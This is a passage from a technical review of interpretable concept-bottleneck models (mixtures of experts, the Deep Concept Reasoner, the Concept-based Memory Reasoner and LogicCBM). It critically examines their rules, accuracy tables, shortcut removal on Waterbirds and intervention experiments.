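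This shows that the mixture's top concepts carry more information about the species, but not that the black box uses them. The score compares two accuracies, so it can be high even if the rebuilt model and the black box make mistakes on different photographs. The similarities are also continuous numbers, which can carry more information than the presence or absence of ten attributes. So a high completeness score doesn't rule out leakage, and it doesn't show that a ten-term rule would identify the bird.

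Ghosh and colleagues set the ten most important concepts to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. With the vision transformer on birds, accuracy fell by 53% for the mixture, 28% for the entropy-based sequential CBM and 42% for the entropy-based post-hoc CBM. They take the mixture's larger drop as a sign that its concepts are more faithful to its predictions.

The test shows that the experts depend on these concepts, and it is more direct evidence than a completeness score. But a large drop can also mean that a model is fragile. A model that relies on "yellow breast" alone cannot recognise the bird once that concept is removed, while one that also uses "yellow belly" still can. The smaller drops of the other models may therefore reflect useful redundancy. Zeroing the concepts also makes the input represent a bird without its most typical features. The training data may contain no such bird,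 so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

In the remaining test, an intervention, the team replaced the most important concepts with their true values, and the mixture outperformed the other models. They then corrected concepts only for the images that the last two experts handle, which the team considers harder. With the vision transformer on birds, correcting 20 concepts raised the mixture's accuracy from 91% to 96%. Both percentages probably refer to all the images the experts cover, not just the harder ones, because 91% is also the experts' accuracy on that full set.

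This is a practical advantage because a person with limited time could use the routing to decide which photographs to check. Ghosh and colleagues did not run the same test on the other models because, they argue, those models cannot directly estimate which images are harder. But a person could simply correct the images on which a model is least confident, and without that comparison it isn't clear that a mixture of experts is needed to find the harder images.

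The gain is also optimistic because the "true" values are species-level labels. Correcting 20 of them gives the model 20 facts about the right species, including some that a person could not have supplied from the photograph.

### Waterbirds: finding and removing a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the class in the training data but has no real connection to it. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately built one into Waterbirds, a 2019 dataset where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They placed birds from CUB-200 on new backgrounds, mostly landbirds in front of forest or bamboo and waterbirds in front of oceans or lakes. A network that relies on the background can classify most of the images correctly, but it will misclassify a duck in a forest.

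Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version they built in the same way. It classified 96% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 67% on land. They then went through three steps:

1. *Detection.* They divided the black box into experts, with the backgrounds included among the concepts. The rule for a waterbird that the model had mistaken for a landbird contained "forest".
2. *Elimination.* They inserted layers for metadata normalization into the black box and trained it further. For each batch of images, these layers use regression to estimate how much of each feature the background explains, then remove that part.
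3. *Verification.* They trained a new concept predictor on the corrected embeddings and divided the black box into experts again. The new rules contained no backgrounds.

The new mixture classified about 90% of waterbirds correctly on both water and land (the published range is 89% to 91%). Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on land and fell by about six on water.

The even accuracy is the best evidence that the correction worked. The absence of backgrounds from the new rules adds little. The experts only receive concepts that the concept predictor recognises with at least 70% accuracy, and the new predictor fell below this threshold for backgrounds, so no rule could have included a forest, whatever the experts had learned. The predictor's failure is more informative, since it suggests that the embeddings no longer carry the background in an easily readable form.

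Ghosh and colleagues didn't edit any rules, though they describe the case as fixing a shortcut by modifying a rule. The rule revealed the shortcut, and retraining the black box with the normalization layers fixed it. Their method also needs someone to suspect the backgrounds in advance and supply them as concepts. Anyone with those background labels could have found the shortcut by comparing the black box's accuracy on water and on land. Rules would be more useful when there are dozens of possible shortcuts and nobody knows which to check.

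Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the result with twelve other training methods. They report the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst of the groups formed by combining the kind of bird with the kind of background. These are the most relevant rows, in percent:

| Method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0 | 63.7 |
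| GroupDRO, which focuses training on the worst group | 91.8 | 90.6 |
| Black box with metadata normalization | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| Experts from that black box | 91.0 | 93.7 |
| Experts plus residual | 90.2 | 92.1 |

The corrected black box has the highest accuracy on the worst group. The figures for the experts can't be right, because they show a higher accuracy on the worst group than on average over all the groups. For the experts alone, the two columns have different coverage (91% and 87%), so they may describe different images. But the last row has the same error, and coverage can't explain it there because the residual handles every image the experts leave out. The figures also conflict with the accuracy of about 90% that the team reports for waterbirds on both backgrounds. The claim that the experts outperform other methods of removing shortcuts needs a corrected table, but the improvement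 in the black box doesn't depend on the experts' figures.

### Chest X-rays and transfer to another hospital

In their paper on chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues extended the method to five conditions, using 220,763 images from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 107 concepts. The rules differ between experts here too. One expert detects effusion from two findings about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and another uses only one of them. These are the AUROC scores:

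| Model | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Sequential CBM, entropy-based | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Post-hoc CBM, entropy-based | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM, entropy-based | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Experts only | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
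| Share of images covered | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The experts match or beat the black box on every condition, but their scores again exclude the images they don't cover. With the residual, the scores are 0.91 for effusion, 0.78 for pneumonia and 0.90 for collapsed lung, each 0.01 below the black box.

Both sets of experiments tested effusion with the same images and the same type of black box, but the results differ considerably. On complete test sets, the mixture's lead over the entropy-based post-hoc CBM, which uses a single entropy-based network, shrank from five points (0.86 against 0.81) to one (0.91 against 0.90). The advantage of using several experts on this task therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the team trained the single-network model.

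The team also tested whether the experts can be adapted to another hospital's images with little retraining. They used CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and treated it as having no concept labels. They ran the old concept predictor on a small sample of the new images, kept the predicted concepts for images that the old black box classified correctly, and used these as provisional labels to train a new concept predictor. They then retrained the selectors and the first three experts on 2.5% to 15% of the Stanford training data, for five passes. They left out the later experts because these specialise in the harder images of the original collection.

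For effusion and enlarged hearts, the retrained experts scored about 5% higher on average than a black box retrained on the same images. Retraining with 2.5% of the data took about 6.5 billion arithmetic operations for the experts and 776 trillion for the black box, more than 100,000 times as many.

Such efficient retraining would help a hospital that has few labelled images. However, the black box's score covers every image, while the experts' score covers only the images that their selectors accept. The comparison of computation is also uneven, because the team retrained the entire black box, including the layers that process the pixels. Retraining only its final layers would have taken much less computation. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the savings to the experts' small size and short input, but they don't mention the computation used to train the new concept predictor, which the experts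 need.

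## Rules written or chosen for each input: the Deep Concept Reasoner and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner

Ghosh and colleagues use neural networks as experts, and each rule describes a prediction that an expert has already made. Two other designs first determine a rule for the input, then apply it to the concept scores to compute the class. The *Deep Concept Reasoner* (DCR) generates a new rule for every input. The *Concept-based Memory Reasoner* (CMR) selects one from a fixed list, which people can read, edit and check before using the model.

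### Generating a rule from concept embeddings

DCR builds on the concept embedding model, which gives each concept a truth degree between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The embedding of "yellow" can hold more information than a truth degree of 0.9, so classifiers that use embeddings are often more accurate. But people can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding, so they couldn't understand a rule about them either. DCR therefore uses the embeddings only to write the rule, which itself refers only to truth degrees (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*).

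Each class has two small networks, which take in the embedding of one concept at a time. The *role* network outputs a number near 1 if the concept should appear in the rule as it is, and near 0 if it should appear with a NOT. The *relevance* network outputs a number near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if the rule should leave it out. DCR then joins the relevant concepts with AND. In the paper's own example, a banana is yellow and not round but may be soft or hard, so the rule is

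banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow

A DCR rule never contains an OR, because different inputs can have different rules. For the exclusive OR of a and b, DCR can use the rule a ∧ ¬b for one input and ¬a ∧ b for another.

### Evaluating the rule in fuzzy logic

The outputs of both networks and the truth degrees can all lie between 0 and 1, so ordinary Boolean logic doesn't apply to them. *Fuzzy logic* extends AND, OR and NOT to such numbers. DCR uses the Gödel version, in which AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts the value from 1. Suppose a concept has truth degree c, role p and relevance r. DCR computes

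match m = min( max(1 − p, c), max(1 − c, p) )

contribution v = max(1 − r, m)

The match measures how closely the role and the truth degree agree. It equals c when the role is 1 and 1 − c when the role is 0. The score of the class is the smallest contribution of any concept, so an irrelevant concept, with r = 0, can't lower the score because it contributes 1.

These are invented numbers for one piece of fruit and the class "banana":

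| Concept | Truth degree c | Role p | Relevance r | Match m | Contribution v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The score is 0.8, and rounding gives the rule "not round and yellow". The role network's output for softness was ambiguous, but this has no effect because softness has such low relevance.

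A green banana with a truth degree of 0.1 for "yellow" would score only 0.1 under the same rule. But its embeddings would also differ, and the role network might output 0.05 for "yellow". The rule would then become "not round and not yellow", and the score would return to 0.8.

A minimum depends only on the lowest value, so raising "yellow" to 1 would leave the score at 0.8. But a rule's score doesn't fall just because the rule is long. Ten terms with a value of 0.9 still give 0.9, whereas multiplying them would give 0.35.

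The fuzzy calculation makes the prediction, and the printed rule is a rounded version of it. For the rules that Barbiero and colleagues list from three of their datasets, the two gave different results on at most 0.02% of inputs.

### How selective the relevance network is

To keep the rules short, the relevance network makes the concepts compete. It converts its raw outputs for all k concepts into shares that add up to 1, takes the logarithm γ of each share, and computes

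rᵢ = sigmoid( γᵢ − τ × average of γ )

The user sets the temperature τ. All the logarithms are negative, so a higher τ raises every relevance and lengthens the rules.

Barbiero and colleagues used a temperature of 100 for five of their six datasets, which removes the competition under this formula. With two concepts, the sigmoid's input is at least about 68, so both relevances are practically 1 whatever the embeddings contain. The minimum is higher with three or 30 concepts.

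The rules on the three artificial datasets fit this calculation, since every rule contains all the available concepts. In one of these datasets, Trigonometry, three hidden numbers each yield a concept (whether the number is positive), but the class depends only on the sum of the first two numbers. The learned rules still include the third concept, as do the "ground-truth" rules that the paper compares them with. On the two non-artificial datasets, the average rule was shorter than the full list of concepts, so the code may differ from the published formula, or the count may leave out some terms.

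### What DCR achieved

The paper compares DCR with logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost, a method that combines many trees. DCR's AUROC was up to about 25% higher than that of interpretable models, meaning those that use only truth degrees. Its advantage was largest on datasets where the truth degrees alone don't determine the class.

In the Dot dataset, for example, the concepts record whether each of two arrows points in roughly the same direction as a fixed reference arrow, and the class is whether the two arrows point in roughly the same direction as each other. Both arrows can roughly match the reference and still be 160 degrees apart, so no fixed rule over these concepts can be right every time. DCR can produce different rules for inputs with identical truth degrees, so the information missing from the concepts enters through the networks that generate the rules.

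DCR also made a large gain on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. The team trained all models on the three most common attributes and tested them on the third, fourth and fifth most common. The interpretable models did little better than guessing, because they had learned nothing about two of the three test attributes. DCR did better because it applies the same two networks to any concept's embedding. This ability is useful if the available concepts change, but the result doesn't show that DCR would beat a simpler model trained on the test attributes.

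The most informative test is MNIST-Addition, which asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. The training data labelled only the sum, not the individual digits. DCR reached an accuracy of 97.4%, while four systems that had been given the rules of addition scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. Across 10,000 training examples, all but one of DCR's rules were correct, and the wrong one, "3 and 6 make 8", occurred once. To get this result, the team had to force the digit recogniser to make clear-cut choices and train a second classifier that used only the recogniser's outputs. Without these measures, DCR could have encoded the digits' identities in the embeddings.

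Rules were much longer on Mutagenicity, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes genetic mutations. They averaged 13.6 terms, compared with 4.8 for a decision tree. Some mention chemical groups known to be toxic, but there was no known correct rule to compare them with.

The team also tested whether the explanation stayed the same when they changed inputs slightly without changing the prediction. DCR's rules didn't change on exclusive OR, Trigonometry or Mutagenicity. They did change on Dot, though less than LIME's explanations. Dot is also the dataset where DCR most needs different rules for similar concepts.

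*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) adds similar rules to text classifiers but doesn't use them for the final answer. With the language model BERT, the rules classified 65.35% of restaurant reviews correctly, compared with 69.26% for the ordinary output.

A rule written for one input doesn't show what DCR would do with another. Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules for all training inputs of a class, round them and join them with OR, but they acknowledge that the result may not match the model's exact reasoning. An input can satisfy a rule in the collection and still receive a different rule. Listing every possible rule in advance is also infeasible, because each concept can be positive, negative or absent, so the 30 concepts in Mutagenicity allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ rules.

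### Choosing from a finite rulebook

CMR limits each class to a small *rulebook*. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), Debot, Giannini and colleagues allowed at most three rules per class for birds, five for celebrity photographs, 15 for restaurant reviews and 20 for sums of digits.

During training, each rule exists as an embedding. A decoder network turns the embedding into three probabilities for each concept, one for each role the concept can have in the rule. The role is *positive* if the concept must be present, *negative* if it must be absent, and *irrelevant* if it doesn't matter. The embedding of an invented rule for crows might decode as follows:

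| Concept | Positive | Negative | Irrelevant | Final role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Positive |
| Curved beak | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 | Negative |
| Long tail | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Irrelevant |

After training, CMR keeps only the most likely role for each concept, which leaves the fixed rule "black wing AND NOT curved beak" and a rulebook that no longer depends on the input.

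A *selector*, which is another neural network, assigns each rule a probability for the current input. It usually works from the image or text itself, or from an embedding of it, rather than from the concepts. The probability of the class is then a sum over all n rules:

P(class) = P(rule 1) × value of rule 1 + … + P(rule n) × value of rule n

The value of a rule is the product of its terms. A positive concept with score c contributes c, a negative one contributes 1 − c, and an irrelevant one contributes 1.

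Suppose the crow rulebook has a second rule, "black wing AND long tail", and a photograph has scores of 0.9 for black wing, 0.3 for curved beak and 0.4 for long tail:

| Rule | Value | Selector's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing ∧ ¬curved beak | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Black wing ∧ long tail | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.072 |

The total is 0.576, so the model predicts "crow". If the selector had given the rules probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the total would be 0.414 and the model would reject the class, even with the same concept scores. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues first rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage. The first rule would then have a value of 1 and the second a value of 0, and the total with the original selector probabilities would be 0.8.

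### Rules as prototypes

Debot and colleagues want each rule to describe a typical member of the class, so they add a factor to the training objective for positive examples. For each concept, the factor is 1 if the concept's role in the rule matches the example, 0.5 if the role is irrelevant and 0 if the role contradicts the example.

Suppose two crows use the same rule. If both have black wings, a positive role for "black wing" scores 1 × 1 = 1 and an irrelevant role scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rule includes the concept. If only one crow has a long tail, a positive or negative role for "long tail" scores 1 × 0 = 0 and an irrelevant role still scores 0.25, so the concept becomes irrelevant.

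CMR's objective favours rules that list everything their examples have in common, whereas the entropy penalty favours the fewest concepts that tell the classes apart. CMR's rules can therefore be very long. The published rule for the sooty albatross shows 19 concepts that must be present. The notation omits concepts that must be absent, and no concept is irrelevant to this rule, so the full rule also requires the other 93 of the 112 concepts to be absent.

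### Why CMR can match any binary classifier

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can represent any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts. The proof needs only three rules:

| Rule | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Every concept irrelevant | Always |
| Every concept positive | Only if all concepts are present |
| Every concept negative | Only if all concepts are absent |

The selector can make a CMR output either yes or no for any list of concepts. For yes, it picks the rule that is always true. For no, it picks "every concept positive" if at least one concept is absent, and "every concept negative" if all are present. A large enough neural network can approximate any classifier, so a CMR with such a network as its selector can too.

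The argument requires a selector that receives the input itself and could solve the task alone. If the selector received only concept scores, two photographs with the same scores would always get the same answer, and CMR would be as limited by its concepts as any other bottleneck model. The selector is therefore a side channel, and Debot and colleagues acknowledge that with these three rules it only acts as a proxy for the class. The theorem guarantees that high accuracy is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are informative to a reader.

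CMR also learned the proof's rulebook in practice. When the team gave it only one concept for CelebA, whether a person has a "five o'clock shadow", it learned the same three rules for predicting black hair, wavy hair and being male: always true, true with a shadow, and true without one. Accuracy stayed high, but Debot and colleagues agree that these rules aren't meaningful.

Removing the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST-Addition caused a milder problem. CMR could no longer express 1 + 3 = 4, so it learned the rule that a sum is 4 if one digit is 3 and no other digit concept is present. 0 + 3 also meets that condition, so the selector has to choose the rule for 1 + 3 but not for 0 + 3.

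### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with DCR, a concept embedding model, a network without concepts, and standard CBMs with different task predictors. All the concept-based models used rounded concepts. The figures are averaged over three runs. For birds, they are AUROC as a percentage, where guessing gives 50. For the other datasets, they are the percentage of inputs for which the model predicts yes or no correctly for every class.

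| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, concepts for 0 and 1 removed | CelebA | Birds | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.02 | 50.60 | 45.15 |
| CBM, hidden layers | 97.41 | 72.51 | 50.29 | 55.83 | 83.70 |
| CBM, decision tree | 96.73 | 77.63 | 49.60 | 51.83 | 83.15 |
| CBM, XGBoost | 96.73 | 76.54 | 50.39 | 62.97 | 83.80 |
| Concept embedding model | 92.44 | 92.94 | 65.44 | 57.03 | 83.30 |
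| DCR | 90.70 | 92.24 | 35.65 | 50.00 | 67.30 |
| No concepts | 83.26 | 83.26 | 65.33 | 64.07 | 88.67 |
| CMR | 97.25 | 94.65 | 63.17 | 60.07 | 85.14 |

(A sixth task, telling odd from even coloured digits, doesn't separate the models, since all of them score about 99%.)

When concepts are missing, CMR beats the ordinary bottleneck models, as one would expect from the theorem. It leads by 17 points on digit sums without 0 and 1 and by almost 13 on CelebA. The concept embedding model, which isn't limited by its concepts either, comes within two points of CMR on those digit sums and is slightly ahead on CelebA. When the concepts are sufficient, as for the full digit sums, CMR does no better than a bottleneck with hidden layers, but its rules are readable.

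The bird results are weak evidence for any of the models. Debot and colleagues used ten of the 200 species, each making up only about 0.5% of the photographs. Even the network without concepts reached an AUROC of only 64, so performing close to it on this task shows little.

DCR does surprisingly badly in this comparison. It scored 90.70% on digit sums, compared with 97.4% in its own paper, and finished last on CelebA. Several researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with DCR is an unlikely cause. The set-up did differ from the one in DCR's paper, using a stricter measure of accuracy, a version of fuzzy logic that multiplies instead of taking the minimum, and a temperature of 10.

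When the team intervened by replacing all predicted digits with the true ones, DCR's accuracy rose from 90.70% to 94.11%, while CMR's rose from 97.25% to 100%. DCR still made mistakes, probably because correcting a truth degree doesn't correct a rule written from a misleading embedding. In this task, CMR's selector worked from the predicted digits, so the corrections could also improve its choice of rule.

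### Inspecting the rulebook

A finite rulebook lets people see every rule that the model could apply. For digit sums, CMR learned correct rules in every run, with one rule for each pair of digits that makes a given sum. For coloured digits, it correctly marked the colours as irrelevant to whether a digit is odd or even.

Inspection can also uncover rules that explain nothing. The published rulebook for restaurant reviews has 12 rules, and in practice the truth of half of them doesn't depend on the review. Two are empty, one for "positive" and one for "negative", so they are true whenever the selector picks them. The other four require the food to be good, bad and not mentioned all at once, so they are effectively always false.

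Some of the remaining rules overlap. If a review calls the food bad, doesn't praise the service, doesn't criticise the ambience and doesn't mention noise, it satisfies one rule for "negative" and another for "positive". A reader can't tell from the rulebook alone which answer the model will give. DCR writes a new rule for each input, so it has no list in which a reader could find such an overlap.

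### Checking a property before deployment

A user may want to be certain that a model will never call a bird a crow unless it has found a black wing. With DCR, they could only check each rule as it appears. With CMR, they can check the whole rulebook in advance. The method adds a true-or-false variable sⱼ for each rule, which is true if the selector picks that rule. The two crow rules above become

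crow ↔ (s₁ ∧ black wing ∧ ¬curved beak) ∨ (s₂ ∧ black wing ∧ long tail)

with the condition that exactly one of s₁ and s₂ is true. A program then looks for a combination of values that satisfies the formula but violates the property. "Every crow has a black wing" passes because both rules require it. "No crow has a curved beak" fails, because the second rule accepts a bird with black wings, a long tail and a curved beak. A property that passes holds no matter which rule the selector picks, so the neural network inside it needs no analysis.

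The guarantee applies only to predicted concepts. If the concept predictor wrongly predicts a black wing for a white bird, the model can classify the bird as a crow without violating the property.

Rounding also matters, because the logic reliably matches the model only when the concepts are rounded first, as they were in the experiments. According to the formula, any bird with black wings, a long tail and no curved beak must be a crow, since it satisfies both rules. But with unrounded scores of 0.6 for black wing, 0.6 for long tail and 0.4 for curved beak, each rule has a value of only 0.36, and the model would not classify the bird as a crow.

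Debot and colleagues checked two kinds of property with a simple program that tries every combination of concepts. For digit sums, they confirmed that no rule relies on one image containing two different digits. For CelebA with 12 concepts, they report that the model can never label a bald person as having wavy hair.

The CelebA result needs an extra assumption. Two of the rulebook's three rules for wavy hair require the person not to be bald. The third requires all 12 concepts to be present, including baldness and blond hair. Debot and colleagues set this rule aside as never true, because nobody is both bald and blond. However, the concept predictor scores each attribute separately, so nothing in the network prevents high scores for both. An image with high scores on all 12 concepts is very unlikely, but anyone checking every possible input must either include that case or state the assumption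 that excludes it.

These are also very modest properties. The team names tests against real safety requirements as future work.

### Editing the rules

Users can add a rule to CMR's rulebook or change a concept's role in an existing rule, for example to stop the model from relying on a person's sex. DCR has no stored rules to edit.

To test this, Debot and colleagues trained CMR on digit sums with at most nine rules per sum, and it learned some rules that merged several pairs of digits. One rule for a sum of 3 covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. They then added all the missing correct rules except one and continued training. In every run, the selector began to use the new rules, and the merged rule turned into the correct one that they had left out.

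The team describes nine rules as too few, but only the sum 9 needs more, since ten pairs of digits add up to it, while only four add up to 3, for example. CMR therefore seems to need spare rules to find the right ones, even for sums that nine rules could cover. The test also relied on people who already knew almost all the correct rules, which are easy to know for addition but much harder for classifying birds or patients.

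In another experiment, the team put rules from a decision tree for restaurant reviews into CMR. Even without learning any rules of its own, CMR was more accurate than the tree, because the selector chose which rule to apply. Allowing it to learn 15 more rules improved accuracy significantly. In both experiments the model trained further after the edit, so the selector could adapt. Neither experiment shows how a finished model performs when someone changes a rule and uses the model without further training.

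The same kind of selector could choose among other readable models, and Debot and colleagues suggest linear ones.

### Deriving concepts from other concepts

CMR explains how concepts lead to a class, but a neural network still predicts the concepts directly from the image. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extend the rules to the concepts themselves. Their hierarchical version, H-CMR, has a separate rulebook for each concept. One of the rules it learned for birds is

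black throat ← ¬yellow throat

The arrow means that when H-CMR selects this rule and the right side is true, it predicts the left side. The rule would be wrong for a white-throated bird, so the model still depends on a neural network to select a different rule. This network uses both the concepts in the rulebook and an embedding of the image.

H-CMR prevents concepts from defining each other in a circle by learning an order for them and allowing each rule to use only earlier concepts. Concepts that end up with only empty rules, called *source concepts*, are predicted directly from the image, so their predictions are as opaque as those of an ordinary CBM. H-CMR then works through the order, selecting and applying a rule for each remaining concept and rounding the result before using it in further rules. Classes can have rules of the same kind. Debot and colleagues stress that the graph formed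 by these rules shows how the model reasons, not what causes what in the world.

This structure lets one intervention correct several concepts. Suppose H-CMR wrongly predicts that a crow has a yellow throat and therefore, by the rule above, that its throat isn't black. If a user sets "yellow throat" to 0, the rule makes "black throat" true, and concepts that depend on "black throat" may change as well. The correction can also change which rules the model selects. In a standard CBM, the user would have to correct each concept separately. However, errors can spread in the same way, from a wrong source concept or a mistaken correction to other concepts.

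Debot and colleagues tested interventions on datasets of birds and digit sums, an artificial dataset with closely related concepts, and CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. A vision-language model supplied the concept labels for CIFAR10. Before any corrections, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as its competitors. As the team corrected more concepts, H-CMR's concept accuracy rose far more than that of a network that predicts each concept independently. It matched or beat two other models designed to pass corrections on to other concepts, neither of which explains its predictions with rules. However, in the main comparison the team corrected concepts in an order taken from H-CMR's own graph, which may have favoured it.

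People can also intervene during training by adding rules, forbidding one concept from depending on another, or forcing a concept to be a source. For digit sums, human-supplied rules defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others, and those ten were made the sources. H-CMR then kept a high accuracy even when most concept labels were missing. The rules helped because correct source concepts automatically led to correct derived ones, and a label for a derived concept also helped to train the sources it depends on. This could save a lot of labelling where experts can state such definitions with confidence.

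## Logic gates, linear experts and symbolic experts: LogicCBM and the Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) chooses among rules that join concepts with AND. Two systems presented at conferences in 2026 use other forms. *LogicCBM* combines pairs of concepts through small logic gates, including exclusive OR, and then adds up the results. The *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (M-CBE) also chooses from a short list, as CMR does, but the entries can be arithmetic formulas instead of Boolean rules.

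### A layer of logic gates

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) leaves the concept predictor of a standard CBM unchanged and adds a layer of *logic neurons* after it. Each neuron applies a logical operation to two concept scores, a and b. A truth table with two inputs has four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible operations. A neuron can use any of them, including trivial ones such as "always true" and "a, whatever b is".

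Boolean operations jump from 0 to 1, which gives training no gradient to follow. The team therefore uses smooth versions that Petersen and colleagues had used in a 2022 network of logic gates:

| Operation | Smooth version |
|---|---|
| a AND b | ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab |
| a implies b | 1 − a + ab |

With scores of exactly 0 or 1, these formulas reproduce the truth tables.

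The design includes a learned matrix for choosing the pairs, with one row per neuron. Each neuron takes the two concepts with the largest weights in its row. But random pairs worked equally well, so the team used those in practice. Pairing concepts that tend to be active together made little difference on animals, but lowered accuracy by about one point on birds and almost four points on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

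The bird model has 250 neurons for 312 concepts. Two concepts can interact only if they share a neuron, and 250 neurons cover about 0.5% of the 48,516 possible pairs. If the random draws are independent, about a fifth of the concepts are in no pair and can't affect the prediction. Many bird attributes overlap, which may be why this does so little harm.

### One gate in numbers

Each neuron learns 16 weights, one per operation, that are never negative and add up to 1. It computes all 16 operations, multiplies each result by its weight, and outputs the largest product. In an invented example, a neuron reads "black wing" (a) and "curved beak" (b) and has put all its weight on four operations. Bird 1 has scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and bird 2 has scores of 0.1 and 0.9:

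| Operation | Weight | Result, bird 1 | Product, bird 1 | Result, bird 2 | Product, bird 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND NOT b | 0.60 | 0.72 | **0.43** | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a XOR b | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.82 | **0.16** |
| a OR b | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Always true | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The neuron outputs 0.43 for bird 1 and 0.16 for bird 2. Its largest weight is on "black wing AND NOT curved beak", so a reader would probably give it that label, but the output for bird 2 comes from exclusive OR. A neuron acts as a single fixed gate only if training pushes one weight close to 1, and Vemuri and colleagues describe no step after training that forces this. To chart the gates behind a class, they run all the class's images through the model and average over the winning operations, so the chart can combine several operations from one neuron.

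### The linear layer on top

A linear layer still makes the final prediction, by computing a weighted sum of all the neurons' outputs for each class. For birds, this takes 250 × 200 = 50,000 weights, compared with 62,400 for a linear layer directly over the 312 concepts.

This arrangement partly gets around the exclusive-OR limit. All 16 smooth operations are combinations of a constant, a, b and the product ab. If every neuron settled on one operation, LogicCBM would be a linear model with 250 products of concepts added. Two concepts that share a neuron could then count in favour of a class when exactly one of them is present.

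The drawback is that no gate is a rule for a class. One published example for the ringed kingfisher is "spotted wing implies black upperparts". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every bird without a spotted wing satisfies it. The statement only contributes to the kingfisher's score, along with up to 249 others. In the conference version, Vemuri and colleagues print only the start of the formulas for two birds, with weights ranging from −0.66 to 0.16.

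The concept names may be unreliable too. The sample concepts listed in the appendix include a blue back, brown upperparts and a cone-shaped bill for the American crow, and a red belly and red wings for the black-footed albatross, a dark brown seabird. Noise from crowd workers could explain an occasional odd label, but this many odd labels suggest that the names may be attached to the wrong columns of the data. This would not affect accuracy, but "black upperparts" in a printed gate could then refer to some other attribute.

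The gates do form complete rules in the team's synthetic tests, where each class is the output of a single neuron with no linear layer after it. One test used CLEVR-Logic, a set of generated images of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders, with each class defined by a logical formula. LogicCBM recovered all three formulas reported and made no errors, while DCR misclassified 0.4% to 1.7% of images. LogicCBM's notation is also shorter, since it writes the exclusive OR of three concepts as a ⊕ b ⊕ c, while the DNF version needs four ANDs of three terms each.

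### Accuracy and corrections

These are validation accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Birds | Animals | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, linear | 75.20 | 88.81 | 55.39 |
| CBM, hidden layer | 72.63 | 89.15 | 65.00 |
| CBM, rounded concepts | 63.57 | 82.97 | 47.40 |
| Label-free CBM | 74.29 | 89.76 | 65.16 |
| LogicCBM | 81.13 | 90.04 | 68.46 |

A label-free CBM uses concepts proposed by a language model. On SUN, a dataset of more than 500 kinds of scene, LogicCBM and the linear CBM both reached about 85%.

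The six-point lead over the linear CBM on birds may be partly due to a weak baseline. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained linear CBM reached about 80% with the same type of image network, although it used 112 cleaned-up concepts instead of 312.

There are also signs of leakage. Vemuri and colleagues trained a LogicCBM directly on the true concept labels for birds, without images, to compare it with a psi network. It beat the psi network by 64% to 51%, but fell 17 points short of the 81% reached by the LogicCBM that reads predicted scores. Since the predicted scores give better accuracy than the true labels, they probably carry information about the species that the concepts don't contain. Reaching 81% also required giving the concept error a weight of only 0.01 in the loss. Accuracy on birds fell to 47% at a weight of 0.1 and to 42% at a weight of 1. The model therefore recognises birds well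 only when training does little to make the scores match the concept labels.

Another test removed eight of the 16 operations, including exclusive OR and implication, and accuracy on birds dropped to 63%. The team concludes that a diverse set of gates matters. But the remaining eight still included AND, OR and each concept on its own, so the model should have done about as well as the linear CBM. It did 12 points worse, which suggests that the gate layer is also hard to train. Stacking layers of gates to combine more than two concepts lowered accuracy to 78% with two layers and 59% with three, though each layer also had fewer neurons.

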